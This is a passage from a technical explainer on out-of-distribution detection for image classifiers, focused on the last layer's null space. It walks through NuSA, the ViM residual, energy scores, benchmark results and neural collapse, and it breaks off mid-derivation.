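# The null space of a classifier's last layer and the detection of out-of-distribution inputs

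## How a classifier's last layer ignores part of its input

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection means deciding whether an input to a trained model comes from the same kind of data as the model's training examples. An image classifier needs this check because it always outputs one of the classes on its list, whatever the picture shows. Many detectors use the class scores from the classifier's last layer. That layer usually turns a long list of numbers into a shorter one, so some changes to the long list don't affect the short one. Evidence that an input is unfamiliar can be lost at this step, and since 2020 several research groups have looked for it in the directions that the last layer ignores.

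### Unfamiliar inputs and how to grade a detector

Inputs that resemble the training data are in-distribution (ID). *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) describes two ways an input can be out-of-distribution (OOD). A covariate shift changes an input's appearance but not its label, as when a classifier trained on photographs receives a cartoon of a cat. A semantic shift introduces a class that was not in the training data, as when a cat-and-dog classifier receives a picture of an aeroplane and neither of its two possible answers is right. Most work on ignored directions concerns semantic shifts. Near-OOD inputs resemble the training classes, while far-OOD inputs clearly differ from them.

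*A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016) gave the problem its standard form, and *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) also credits Hendrycks and Gimpel with its name. In one of their experiments, they fed random noise to a network trained on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. The network gave its top class a probability of 91% on average, so a high probability alone doesn't show that an input is a digit. The probability is still useful for ranking inputs, because real digits tend to get an even higher one. In a random pair of one digit and one noise image, the digit had the higher top probability about 90% of the time.

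That 90% is an AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the probability that the score rates a random ID input as more familiar than a random OOD input. Ties count as one half (*Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty*, 2026), so an uninformative score has an AUROC of 50%.

FPR95 is the share of OOD inputs that pass when the threshold is set so that 95% of ID inputs pass, which is closer to how a detector is used in practice. Lower is better, and an uninformative score gives 95%. The two metrics can give different impressions of the same detector. *Activation Subspaces for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Zöngür, Hesse and Roth, 2025) reports results for the top softmax probability of a ResNet-50, a widely used convolutional network, trained on the thousand classes of the ImageNet photograph collection. On far-OOD images, its AUROC of 85.2% looks respectable, but its FPR95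 was 51.5%, meaning that about half of those images passed. On near-OOD images, its AUROC was 76.0% and its FPR95 was 65.7%.

### Scores that read only the logits

Just before its last linear layer, a classifier computes a feature vector h, a list of d numbers that summarises the input. The last layer multiplies h by a weight matrix W and adds a bias vector b:

logits = Wh + b

With C classes, W has C rows and d columns. Each row is the weight vector of one class, and each logit is an unbounded score for that class. The softmax function turns the logits ℓ₁, …, ℓ_C into probabilities:

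pᵢ = exp(ℓᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(ℓⱼ)

A logit-based detector reduces the C logits to one number. Hendrycks and Gimpel used the largest pᵢ, the maximum softmax probability. In *Scaling Out-of-Distribution Detection for Real-World Settings*, Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues (2019) pointed out that this works poorly when there are many similar classes. The classifier may spread its probability for an ordinary photograph of a dog over several similar breeds, and the low maximum then makes the detector more likely to flag the photograph as out-of-distribution. They used the largest logit instead. For a ResNet-50 trained on the scene dataset Places365, this raised the mean AUROC from 76.0% to 85.8%. On CIFAR-10, which has small images in ten distinct classes, the gain was only 0.14 points, which may be why earlier researchers, working at small scale, had missed it.

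The energy score comes from Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*:

energy = log Σⱼ exp(ℓⱼ)

In this form, which *Catalyst* (2026) also uses, a high value suggests a familiar input. Liu and colleagues define energy itself with a minus sign in front, following physics, and some later papers keep it. With a CIFAR-10 network and six OOD datasets, they found an average FPR95 of 33.0% for energy against 51.0% for the maximum softmax probability. Their explanation rests on an identity that takes one line to check from the definitions:

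log(maximum softmax probability) = maximum logit − energy

Both terms on the right tend to be higher for ID inputs, so the subtraction cancels some of the evidence. The paper illustrates this with two images, one from CIFAR-10 and one from a dataset of house numbers that the network wasn't trained on. Their top probabilities are almost the same, at 1.0 and 0.99, while their energies are 11.19 and 7.11.

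In the ImageNet comparison by Zöngür and colleagues, energy beat the maximum softmax probability on far-OOD images, with an AUROC of 89.5%, but only tied with it on near-OOD images. All three scores are still the usual baselines for new detectors, and *TriScore* (2026) describes them as strong ones. *SABRE* (2026) contrasts them with a second family of detectors, which measure where h lies among the training features, for example by its distance to the nearest class mean. These detectors can use all d numbers in h, while logit-based detectors can use only the C logits, and C is usually smaller than d.

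### Row space and null space

The logit of class i is a dot product plus a constant, wᵢ·h + bᵢ, where wᵢ is the weight vector of that class. It depends on how far h extends along wᵢ. Moving h at right angles to wᵢ does nothing to this logit, and moving it at right angles to all C weight vectors does nothing to any logit. The directions of this last sort make up the null space of W:

null space of W = all v in R^d with Wv = 0

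The row space of W is the span of the class weight vectors, that is, everything one can build by scaling and adding them. Each of the two spaces contains exactly the vectors perpendicular to the whole of the other. Every feature vector therefore splits in exactly one way into a row-space component and a null-space component, and two projection matrices carry out the split:

P_row = Wᵀ(WWᵀ)⁺W

P_null = I − P_row

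Here I is the identity matrix and ⁺ marks the Moore–Penrose pseudoinverse, which equals the ordinary inverse whenever that exists. In the first formula, multiplying h by W gives the dot product of h with each class vector. Multiplying by (WWᵀ)⁺ then corrects for the overlap between class vectors that are not perpendicular, and multiplying by Wᵀ turns the result into a feature vector. Since Wh is the logits minus the bias, W, b and the logits are enough to compute the row-space component P_row h exactly, but the logits contain no information about the null-space component.

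The proof of that last statement takes two lines. Let v be any vector in the null space and g any function of the logits:

W(h + v) + b = Wh + Wv + b = Wh + b, because Wv = 0

g(W(h + v) + b) = g(Wh + b)

The function g can be the maximum softmax probability, the maximum logit, the energy, the entropy of the class probabilities, or a second neural network trained on logits to detect out-of-distribution inputs. No choice of g can distinguish the two feature vectors, because both produce the same C logits. *FEVER-OOD* (Isaac-Medina, Che and colleagues, 2024) derives this result for the energy score, and *Is Complex Training Necessary for Long-Tailed OOD Detection?* (Peng, Chen and Gu, 2026) calls it the "classifier-null blind spot". Conversely, if two feature vectors give the same logits, their difference lies in the null space. An AUROC calculation counts such a pair as a tie worth one half,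 the same as the expected value of a random guess.

The null space consists of directions in feature space, and these can combine features that the layer uses. Suppose a layer has a single output with weights 1 and −1 on two features. Both features affect the output, but raising both by the same amount leaves it unchanged, so the null space runs along (1, 1). In a trained network the ignored directions are typically mixtures of this kind, so inspecting features one at a time will not reveal them.

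Because the two components are perpendicular, Pythagoras' theorem applies to their lengths:

‖h‖² = ‖P_row h‖² + ‖P_null h‖²

The null-space share of a feature vector h is ‖P_null h‖ / ‖h‖, a number between 0 and 1. *Outlier Detection through Null Space Analysis of Neural Networks* (Cook, Zare and Gader, 2020) introduced the null space to outlier detection. Its NuSA score is the complementary ratio, ‖P_row h‖ / ‖h‖. The paper calls the row space the "column space", as does *ViM* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2022), which writes W with one column per class.

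### An example with three features

A classifier with three features, two classes and no bias might have the class weight vectors w₁ = (1, 0, 0) and w₂ = (0, 1, 0). Its logits are then the first two features. The row space is the plane of those two coordinates, and the null space is the third axis.

Two inputs produce the feature vectors (4, 1, 0.5) and (4, 1, 6). Both have logits (4, 1). The top probability is e⁴ / (e⁴ + e¹) = 0.953 in each case, the maximum logit is 4, and the energy is log(e⁴ + e¹) = 4.05. No logit-based detector can rank one above the other. The features themselves are far apart:

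| Feature vector | Logits | Top probability | Energy | Length of null-space component | Null-space share | NuSA score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (4, 1, 0.5) | (4, 1) | 0.953 | 4.05 | 0.5 | 0.12 | 0.99 |
| (4, 1, 6) | (4, 1) | 0.953 | 4.05 | 6 | 0.82 | 0.57 |

The algebra alone is not enough to tell whether (4, 1, 6) or (4, 1, 0.5) is the out-of-distribution input. If the third feature is typically near zero in the training images, a value of 6 is suspicious. If it is typically near 6, then (4, 1, 0.5) is the unusual vector, and a detector that flags large null-space shares would flag the normal vector and miss the unusual one.

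### How large the null space is

The null space of W has dimension d − rank(W), by the rank–nullity theorem. The rank is the number of linearly independent class vectors, and it cannot exceed C or d. The null space therefore has dimension at least d − C, whatever the weights are.

| Network | Features d | Classes C | Dimension of the null space |
|---|---|---|---|
| 512-feature network, ten classes | 512 | 10 | at least 502 |
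| ResNet-50 on ImageNet | 2,048 | 1,000 | at least 1,048 |
| ViT-B/16 on ImageNet | 768 | 1,000 | normally 0 |

A ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 has the shape in the top row. The null space dimension is given as "at least" because the class vectors may be linearly dependent. If the ten vectors summed to zero, for example, the rank would drop to 9 and the null space would grow to 503 dimensions.

*An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) introduced the Vision Transformer. One version, ViT-B/16, has 768 features, which feed a single linear layer after fine-tuning. A thousand class vectors will normally span the whole 768-dimensional space, leaving only the zero vector in the null space. The two-line proof still holds in that case, but there is no part of the input for the layer to ignore.

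Null-space shares can also be large simply because the null space has many dimensions. For a vector that points in a uniformly random direction, the expected square of the share equals the fraction of dimensions that belong to the null space. This gives a typical share of about 0.99 in the 512-feature network and about 0.72 in ResNet-50. Real features are very different from random directions, but the calculation shows why a share of 0.9 should not be treated as meaningful by itself. A difference in share between ID and OOD inputs to the same network could be informative.

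### A direction that only the probabilities miss

Softmax loses one further piece of information. Add the same number α to every logit, and each exponential grows by the factor exp(α), in the numerator and the denominator alike. The factor cancels, and the probabilities stay as they were. Zöngür and colleagues ask which movement of the features has this effect. It has to be a vector p with Wp = **1**, where **1** is the list of C ones, and their answer is

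p = W⁺**1**

When W has full row rank, meaning that its C class vectors are linearly independent, WWᵀ has an inverse and W⁺ = Wᵀ(WWᵀ)⁻¹. Then p = W⁺**1** satisfies Wp = WWᵀ(WWᵀ)⁻¹**1** = **1**. The vector p lies in the row space, because Wᵀ times any vector is a linear combination of the class vectors. It is not in the null space, because adding it to the layer's input raises every logit by 1.

When there are more classes than features, as in ViT-B/16, W cannot have full row rank, and in general no feature direction raises all logits by exactly the same amount. If the class vectors sum to zero, W⁺**1** is the zero vector, so no such direction exists.

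Moving from h to h + αp leaves the maximum softmax probability unchanged but raises both the maximum logit and the energy by α. In the three-feature classifier, p = (1, 1, 0). Adding 2p to (4, 1, 0.5) gives (6, 3, 0.5), with logits (6, 3). The top probability is still 0.953, but the energy rises from 4.05 to 6.05. Similarly, the house-number image that Liu and colleagues show has nearly the same probability as the CIFAR-10 image paired with it, but its energy is about four units lower. If W has full row rank, a detector based on probabilities ignores one more dimension than a detector based on energy. For ResNet-50, the totals are 1,049 and 1,048. The extra dimension is only one of about two thousand, but the results for energy and the maximum logit suggest that it can be informative.

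### A theorem and an empirical claim

The case for looking in the null space rests on a theorem and an empirical claim. It is a theorem that logit-based detectors cannot use the part of the features that lies in the null space. The empirical claim is that this part is disproportionately large for OOD inputs, which may be true for some trained networks and real datasets but not others.

The theorem concerns vectors in feature space, and it does not guarantee that there are two actual images whose features differ only by a null-space vector. An out-of-distribution input that changes the null-space component will often change the logits too, and then the energy score can detect it. The analysis identifies a component of the features that does not affect classifier scores, but Peng and colleagues are explicit that this does not make those scores weak.

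One argument for expecting out-of-distribution inputs to be detectable in the null space starts from training. Under the usual cross-entropy loss, the gradient with respect to h is Wᵀ(p − y), where p is now the vector of predicted probabilities and y has a 1 for the correct class and 0 elsewhere. That gradient is a combination of class vectors, so the loss directly pushes features only within the row space. Zöngür and colleagues infer that the network keeps some of its random initial state along the ignored directions, and that features there still encode information about the input. This doesn't strictly follow from the gradient, because the row space shifts as W changes during training and all feature directions depend on the same earlier layers. More importantly, the argument applies equally to in-distribution and out-of-distribution inputs, so it explains why null-space features might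 be informative but not why they would be larger for out-of-distribution images.

Whether the null space helps detect OOD inputs depends on where their features fall. Ben Ammar, Belkhir and colleagues (2023) report in *NECO* that over long training the average OOD feature vector becomes nearly perpendicular to the average feature vectors of the ID classes. This supports using the null space for detection to the extent that those class averages line up with the class weights. Li and colleagues give a reason for doubt. A network trained only to tell cars from trucks need not learn features that distinguish a dog from both. The dog's feature vector may then resemble a truck's, including in its null-space component.

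Comparisons between detectors give only indirect evidence. Wang and colleagues compared logit-based scores, such as energy, with the length of the principal-subspace residual, the part of a feature vector outside the directions in which training features vary most. On BiT, a ResNet variant with more features than classes, the residual had a mean AUROC of 84.1% over four OOD datasets, against 78.5% for energy. On ViT-B/16, whose last layer has no null space, energy did better, with 94.9% against 92.9% for the residual. These results are what one would expect if BiT's logits were missing important information.

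Still, this is weak support. The ViT model had also been pretrained on the much larger ImageNet-21K, which improved nearly every score, and the residual depends on the variance of the training data, so it differs from the null space of W. Even on BiT, the average combines opposite results. The residual scored far higher on images of textures (97.7% to 81.1%) but lower on photographs of plants and animals from iNaturalist (76.8% to 84.5%). A proper test must measure the null-space component itself, for ID and OOD inputs to the same network, and then check whether adding it to the logits catches OOD inputs that the logits alone miss.

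## Null Space Analysis, from CIFAR-10 to ImageNet

In 2020, Cook and colleagues were the first to test the null space as an outlier detector, using the small photographs of CIFAR-10. Their method, Null Space Analysis (NuSA), measures what share of a layer's input lies in the row space of the layer's weights, and flags the input if that share is low. In 2022, Wang and colleagues applied the same score to a classifier for the thousand ImageNet classes. It worked very well on photographs of textures but much less well on photographs of plants.

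### From badly cut letters to the null space

The idea has roots in handwriting recognition. Paul Gader, one of the three people who developed NuSA, worked in the 1990s on software that reads handwritten words for the US Postal Service. *Handwritten Word Recognition with Character and Inter-Character Neural Networks* (Gader, Mohamed and Chiang, 1997) describes a system that cuts the image of a word into small pieces and joins neighbouring pieces in many ways. Neural networks then score how well each joined segment matches each letter. Many segments are halves of letters or two letters run together, and a good network should give these a low score for every letter. *Hybrid fuzzy-neural systems in handwritten word recognition* (Chiang and Gader, 1997) sets the same requirement.

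Gader and colleagues addressed this problem by adding a 27th output for non-characters to the 26 letter outputs, and by training on bad segments as well as good ones. This works when a developer can collect examples of the bad inputs in advance. Their networks also became narrower at every layer. One version had 120 inputs, hidden layers of 65 and 39 units, and 27 outputs, so its input could change in at least 55 independent directions (120 − 65) without affecting any output.

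The other inspiration was a set of "fooling images", which people cannot recognise but networks classify with 99.99% confidence. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014) found them using evolutionary algorithms and gradient ascent in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*. In one case the network labelled white-noise static as a lion.

Cook and colleagues contrast such images with the better-known kind of adversarial example, in which a change too small for a person to notice changes the network's output. Null-space noise can ruin a picture for a human viewer without changing the output, and in a network with one linear layer, it can be arbitrarily strong. Such noise is one of several possible sources of fooling images. Nguyen and colleagues, for example, searched directly for high class scores without using the null space.

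### Computing the score

The NuSA score of a feature vector is ‖P_row h‖ / ‖h‖. The formula for P_row contains a matrix inverse, which Cook and colleagues avoid with a QR decomposition. This procedure replaces the class weight vectors with perpendicular vectors of length one that span the same space. It scales the first class vector to length one, removes from the second whatever lies along the first, scales what is left, and continues in the same way. With W of size C × d and linearly independent rows, the result is

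Wᵀ = QR

where Q has C perpendicular unit columns and R is a triangular C × C matrix. Since QᵀQ = I, the projection simplifies:

P_row = Wᵀ(WWᵀ)⁻¹W = QR(RᵀR)⁻¹RᵀQᵀ = QQᵀ

NuSA(h) = ‖Qᵀh‖ / ‖h‖

The decomposition is needed only once per network. After that, scoring an input takes one multiplication by a matrix the same size as the last layer.

In the three-feature classifier from the previous section, the class vectors (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0) are already perpendicular and of length one. Qᵀh is therefore just the first two features:

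NuSA(4, 1, 0.5) = √17 / √17.25 = 0.993

NuSA(4, 1, 6) = √17 / √53 = 0.566

Any threshold between these values separates the two inputs, which no logit-based detector can tell apart. The score is also the cosine of the angle between the feature vector and the row space. This angle is about 7° for the first vector and 56° for the second.

If the second class vector in the example were (1, 1, 0), the logits would change, but the row space would be the same plane and both NuSA scores would stay the same. Doubling the feature vector (4, 1, 6) to (8, 2, 12) raises the energy from 4.05 to 8.00 and leaves the NuSA score at 0.566. Unlike energy, the NuSA score does not depend on which class an input resembles or how long its feature vector is.

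### The training term and the test rule

Cook and colleagues wanted one network to classify and to detect outliers, so they added the score to the training loss:

total loss = L(θ, x) + λ Σ_l ‖P(W_l)x_l‖ / ‖x_l‖

Here L is the usual classification loss, θ stands for the network's weights, and the sum runs over the fully connected layers. For each layer l, x_l is the layer's input, W_l its weight matrix and P(W_l) the projection onto the row space of W_l. The constant λ, set to 0.1, controls the strength of the added term.

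At test time the network computes its class scores and the NuSA score in the same pass. If the NuSA score is above a threshold, the network outputs the class with the highest class score. Otherwise it labels the input an outlier. The method doesn't require training a second model or searching stored training features.

### The CIFAR-10 experiment

Cook and colleagues trained a WideResNet, a convolutional network with unusually wide layers, on 47,500 CIFAR-10 images. They then removed its output layer and fed its features into a small fully connected network with 64 inputs and 32 hidden units. They trained this small network on between two and nine "known" classes and kept the other classes as outliers for testing. There are 1,012 ways to choose the known classes, and 252 of them give five known and five unknown.

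The added term made almost no difference to classification accuracy. Networks trained with and without it had nearly identical averages and heavily overlapping error bars. The comparison covered only the first twenty class combinations that a Python function listed for each number of known classes, and many of the same classes recur in them. With the classes in their usual order, all twenty combinations of five classes include aeroplanes, cars and birds.

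For outlier detection, Cook and colleagues averaged results over all 252 five-and-five splits and compared NuSA with detectors from PyOD, a Python toolbox. NuSA beat several of them. It lost to three:

- angle-based outlier detection, which uses the distances and angles between points
- the distance to the nearest neighbours in the training data
- the local outlier factor, which compares how crowded the surroundings of a point are with how crowded its neighbours' surroundings are

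Cook and colleagues looked more closely at one split, with aeroplanes, birds, dogs, horses and trucks as the known classes. NuSA's average scores for known and unknown images seemed further apart than the other methods' averages, but its scores were also more spread out, so the two groups overlapped more. AUROC depends on this overlap, so a large gap between averages doesn't help if the scores in both groups are widely spread.

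These comparisons leave out two important baselines. One is the maximum softmax probability of the same small network, which would show whether NuSA adds anything beyond the logits. The other is the NuSA score of a network trained without the extra term. Without it, we can't tell whether any success came from training with that term or from a property that ordinary networks already have.

### Problems with the features, the loss and the multi-layer claim

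The WideResNet had learned all ten classes before the experiment began, so its features were already good at separating the "unknown" classes from the known ones. A real outlier would not belong to a class the network had been trained on, so the absolute detection rates are probably too optimistic. Every detector benefited from the earlier training, so the ranking may still be informative. However, the neighbour-based methods may have benefited more than NuSA, since a classifier trained on ten classes tends to gather each class into its own cluster.

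The printed loss also contradicts the test rule. Training minimises the loss, so the added term lowers the row-space share of the training data, but the test rule treats inputs with a low row-space share as outliers. Cook and colleagues say they aim to push everything into the null space "except for the classes that exist in the training sets". This aim fits the test rule, but it would require a minus sign in front of the added term.

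The contradiction is clearest in the small network's first layer. Its inputs are WideResNet features, which stay fixed while the small network trains, so the added term can change only the weights. The term favors weights whose row space contains little of the length of the known classes' feature vectors. Feature vectors from an unknown class would tend to have more of their length in that space, and so a higher NuSA score.

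The histograms in the paper's appendix follow the printed test rule, which treats inputs with low scores as outliers. The code may have used the opposite sign from the formula. The term's weight of 0.1 may also have been too small to have much effect, which would fit the unchanged accuracy.

The third problem is Cook and colleagues' claim about networks with several layers, that if an input z produces a null-space vector at any layer, z can be added to a normal input without changing the network's output. This is true for the first layer, where W₁z = 0 implies W₁(x + z) = W₁x. It doesn't follow for later layers, because there is a nonlinear function between them and the input.

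A network with two inputs is enough for a counterexample. Its hidden units compute a₁ = max(0, x₁) and a₂ = max(0, x₂), and its output is a₁ − a₂. The null space of the output layer runs along (1, 1). The input z = (1, 1) produces the hidden vector (1, 1), so according to the claim, adding z should never change the output:

x = (2, −3) gives hidden vector (2, 0) and output 2

x + z = (3, −2) gives hidden vector (3, 0) and output 3

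The claim requires the hidden vector of x + z to equal the sum of the hidden vectors of x and z, which is generally not the case. Adding z to x leaves the output unchanged only if it changes the hidden vector by a null-space vector, and whether it does depends on x. The argument about the last layer still holds, because there the null-space vector is added directly to the features and only a linear map follows.

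### The 2022 retest on ImageNet

Wang and colleagues used only the last layer and dropped the training term. They computed NuSA scores from the existing weights of a published BiT model, which has 2,048 features and 1,000 classes and was trained on ImageNet alone. Their test therefore avoids all three problems. It measures whether unfamiliar images fall further into the null space of a classifier that had no special training.

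They did make one change to the score. NuSA is a ratio of lengths, and a length depends on where the origin is. The last layer has a bias vector b, so a feature vector of zero doesn't produce logits of zero. Wang and colleagues moved the origin to a point o that does:

o = −W⁺b

W(h − o) = Wh + WW⁺b = Wh + b

The last step holds when the class vectors are linearly independent. The vector o lies in the row space, so moving the origin changes only the row-space component of a feature vector. If the three-feature classifier had the bias (1, −1), the new origin would be (−1, 1, 0), and (4, 1, 6) would become (5, 0, 6). Its null-space component would still have length 6, but its NuSA score would rise from 0.566 to 5/√61 ≈ 0.640.

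On the texture photographs, NuSA reached an AUROC of 95.50%, compared with 81.09% for the energy score. The best method that used only logits or probabilities reached 86.92%. This was KL matching, which compares an image's class probabilities with the average probabilities for each class. So the null space, or at least the angle to it, carried a lot of evidence that these detectors missed.

The principal-subspace residual did better still, at 97.66%. At the threshold that accepts 95% of ImageNet images, the residual accepted 11% of the textures, while energy accepted 74%. Wang and colleagues calculated the residual from 200,000 training images, using the 1,000 directions that held most of the features' squared length as the principal subspace. *Out-Of-Distribution Detection With Subspace Techniques And Probabilistic Modeling Of Features* (2020), by Ndiour, Ahuja and Tickoo, is a forerunner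 from the same year as NuSA. It reduces features to a linear or nonlinear subspace and uses the reconstruction error as a score.

On iNaturalist, a set of 10,000 photographs of plant species that are not among the ImageNet classes, the residual scored 76.76%, below energy and even further below KL matching, which reached 92.95%. Wang and colleagues found that the residual scored higher than NuSA on both image sets, so NuSA must have scored below 76.76% on iNaturalist.

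Their explanation is that both feature scores are class-agnostic. Telling an unfamiliar plant from a familiar one depends on fine differences between particular classes, and neither score contains any information about particular classes. The lengths of the residuals point the same way. The plants had the shortest average residual of the four OOD sets, and the textures had by far the longest:

| OOD images | Mean residual length | Residual AUROC | Energy AUROC | KL matching AUROC |
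|---|---|---|---|---|
| iNaturalist (plants) | 4.65 | 76.76% | 84.47% | 92.95% |
| OpenImage-O (varied photographs) | 5.04 | 80.58% | 84.77% | 88.96% |
| ImageNet-O (chosen to fool classifiers) | 5.16 | 81.57% | 63.59% | 65.68% |
| Textures | 8.16 | 97.66% | 81.09% | 86.92% |

The ranking by residual length matches the ranking by residual AUROC, as expected. The AUROCs of energy and KL matching don't follow this order, so the two methods must rely on different evidence. Wang and colleagues then combined the residual with the logits in a single score, ViM.

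### Ignored directions and rare directions

NuSA and the residual both measure how much of a feature vector lies outside a chosen subspace. In the BiT experiment, both excluded parts had about 2,048 − 1,000 = 1,048 dimensions. But the null space depends only on the weights, whereas the residual directions depend only on the training features. Training features can vary a lot along a direction that has no effect on the classifier's output.

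The three-feature classifier ignores its third feature, so its null space is the third axis. Suppose that in training images the first and third features vary widely and the second is always close to zero. The low-variance direction is then the second axis, which the classifier uses. An input with an unusual second feature has a large residual, and its logits change too. An input with a large third feature has a low NuSA score but an ordinary residual, because large values of that feature are common in training images.

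This may partly explain why the residual did better than NuSA in 2022. But computing the residual requires the training data, or at least a summary of it, whereas NuSA requires only W and b.

However, the 2022 comparison cannot show which subspace is better, because NuSA, unlike the residual, also divides by the length of the feature vector. That division could account for some of the gap between 95.50% and 97.66%.

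Trained networks contain ignored directions with high variance. Zöngür and colleagues examined the softmax-invariant direction of a ResNet-50, which raises all logits equally. It aligned with many high-variance directions in the training features, especially the highest-variance one. A method that uses only low-variance directions would discard much of it. They later compared null-space and low-variance bases within a single detector, and the null-space basis did better on far-OOD images.

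The difference between NuSA and the residual is even clearer in Vision Transformers. The last layer of ViT-B/16 has no null space, so every input has a NuSA score of exactly 1, while the residual still reaches an AUROC of 92.21% on textures. For the null space to help in an ordinary network like BiT, the features of the training images must lie mostly outside it, and neural collapse is one reason they might.

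### What the texture photographs contain

The texture result is the strongest evidence for NuSA, but a year later *In or Out?* (Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein, 2023) showed that some texture images contain objects from the thousand ImageNet classes and so are not out-of-distribution. Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein inspected 400 random images from each of the common OOD sets for ImageNet and counted how many showed such objects. The "striped" textures, for example, were often the stripes of a zebra, which is an ImageNet class.

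Wang and colleagues had removed four texture categories that overlapped with ImageNet classes, but Bitterwolf and colleagues still found ImageNet objects in about 20% of the remaining images. They also found them in about 20% of ImageNet-O, but in far fewer of the images in OpenImage-O (4.9%) and the iNaturalist plants (2.5%).

One can work out what this implies for the scores. AUROC is an average over the OOD images, so the figure for the whole texture set is

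AUROC = 0.8 × (AUROC on real outliers) + 0.2 × (AUROC on images with ImageNet objects)

A perfect detector of new classes would score 100% on the first part and about 50% on the second, where there is nothing to detect, for a total of about 90%. NuSA and the residual both scored higher. Even if both methods ranked every real outlier correctly, the residual needed at least 88% on the images with ImageNet objects to reach its total of 97.66%, and NuSA needed at least 77.5% to reach its own total.

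So both scores rated many pictures of familiar objects as unfamiliar. This is probably because they respond to the look of a close-up texture photograph, which differs from a typical ImageNet photograph whether or not it shows a known class. In the previous section's terms, some of what they detect is covariate shift. Detecting that can be useful, but it isn't the same as recognising a new class. The 20% is an estimate from a sample of 400, but the argument would still hold if the true figure were somewhat lower.

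The contamination also made energy look worse than it was. If energy ranked the images with ImageNet objects like ordinary ImageNet images, its AUROC on the real outliers was about 89%, not 81%. Bitterwolf and colleagues saw a similar effect when they cleaned several OOD sets and retested two other detectors on a Vision Transformer, both of which improved substantially.

ImageNet-O needs caution for a different reason, which is that its images were selected because a ResNet-50 gave them confident wrong answers. This puts confidence-based scores at a disadvantage. On the two remaining sets, iNaturalist and OpenImage-O, which are cleaner and less adversarial, energy beat the residual. Wang and colleagues had warned that a set with a single theme, such as textures, is easy to "hack", and they built OpenImage-O to be more varied.

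### Later tests

The 2020 and 2022 figures are now mainly of historical interest, since newer studies use other networks, more carefully checked images and stronger methods for comparison. A method closely related to NuSA, from *Frustratingly Easy Feature Reconstruction for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2025), did well in one of these studies. It scales each feature vector to length one and measures how much of it lies along the strongest directions of the row space. If it kept all the directions, this would be the NuSA score without the shift of origin.

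With a ResNet-50, the score from Wang, Lu and colleagues had an AUROC of 95.66% on textures, against 88.89% for energy. It also beat energy on iNaturalist, by 95.37% to 94.17%, so a class-agnostic score need not fail on plants. The difference from the 2022 results may be due to the network, which they trained with a contrastive loss that pulls images of the same class together in feature space. On CIFAR-10, their score beat energy by about one percentage point, both for near-OOD images from CIFAR-100 and for images of house numbers.

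The benefit of adding the residual to the logits also depended on the images. In tests by Zöngür and colleagues on a standard ResNet-50, the combined score averaged 92.68% AUROC on far-OOD images, compared with 89.47% for energy alone. On near-OOD images it was worse than energy, at 72.08% compared with 75.89%. *CORE* (2026) reports an average AUROC for the combined score of 82.4% over eight OOD sets with a ResNet-50 and 77.4% with a ViT-B. The 2022 average for ViT-B/16 was 96.2% on four sets. Harder images probably explain much of the drop, and the model weights may also differ.

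There is also no type of network on which the residual is always the best score. *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier, 2025) compared many detectors on classifiers trained on CIFAR and TinyImageNet. Residual and reconstruction scores were mostly in the leading group on fine-tuned Vision Transformers. On convolutional networks, which both the 2020 and 2022 NuSA tests used, other families of scores led. Scores based on the margin between classes did best on near-OOD images, and scores based on the geometry of the features became more competitive as the images grew less familiar.

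*Don't Replace, Complement* (2026) offers an explanation for the weakness on near-OOD images. Far-OOD images activate fewer class-specific feature directions, so a single overall measure such as the residual can detect them. Near-OOD images activate those directions much as familiar images do, and the residual hardly changes. Far-OOD images do not necessarily have large residuals, though. OpenOOD, the benchmark Zöngür and colleagues used for their near and far averages, counts textures and iNaturalist as far-OOD, but in the 2022 results iNaturalist's plant images had little more than half the average residual length of the textures.

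## Neural collapse and where unfamiliar features fall

A null-space detector works only if training inputs have small, or at least predictable, null-space components and unfamiliar inputs don't. Theory gives good reasons to expect the first condition to hold, especially late in training. It predicts much less about unfamiliar inputs, and two quite different explanations fit most of the measurements.

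### How training treats the ignored directions

The cross-entropy loss for an input of class k is −ℓ_k + log Σⱼ exp(ℓⱼ), and its gradient with respect to the logits is p − y, the predicted probabilities minus the label vector. Since the logits are Wh + b, the gradient with respect to the features is Wᵀ(p − y), as in the first section, and it lies in the row space of W. In the three-feature classifier, if (4, 1, 6) belongs to the first class, this gradient is (−0.047, 0.047, 0). The loss is the same whether the third feature is 6, 0 or 600, so the loss alone doesn't push the features' null-space component toward zero.

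A penalty on the size of the feature vector h pushes its null-space component toward zero. If the training objective includes (λ/2)‖h‖², the objective's gradient within the null space is λP_null h, which is zero only when the null-space component is zero. In the example, changing the 6 to 0 lowers ‖h‖² from 53 to 17 without changing the classification loss.

Most networks are trained with weight decay, which penalises weights instead of features and shrinks every weight slightly at each step. Suppose the features come from a linear layer, h = Ax. The gradient for A is Wᵀ(p − y)xᵀ, so the part of A that feeds the null space, P_null A, has no gradient. As long as W stays fixed, weight decay steadily shrinks that part towards zero.

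The gradient for W is (p − y)hᵀ, and the entries of p − y sum to zero, so gradient steps never change the sum of the class vectors in W. Weight decay shrinks that sum toward zero. In *The Familiarity Hypothesis*, Dietterich and Guyer (2022) found that the class weights on each feature in their trained network summed to almost exactly zero, which they attributed to small initial weights and weight decay.

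### Neural collapse

Papyan, Han and Donoho described neural collapse in 2020. It sets in when training continues after the network already classifies every training example correctly. Write μ_c for the mean feature vector of class c and μ_G for the mean over all training data. Four things then happen together:

- The features of each class gather at their class mean μ_c.
- The centred class means, μ_c − μ_G, become equally long, and the cosine between any two of them approaches −1/(C − 1). This is the widest equal spacing that C centred vectors can have.
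- Each class weight vector w_c comes to point in the same direction as its centred class mean, a property known as self-duality.
- The classifier's choice comes to match the class with the nearest mean.

Liu and Qin (2023), in *Detecting Out-of-distribution through the Lens of Neural Collapse*, combine the gathering of features with self-duality. If h approaches μ_c, and μ_c − μ_G points along w_c, then

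h − μ_G → λw_c, with λ = ‖μ_c − μ_G‖ / ‖w_c‖

Class vectors have no null-space component, so projecting both sides onto the null space gives

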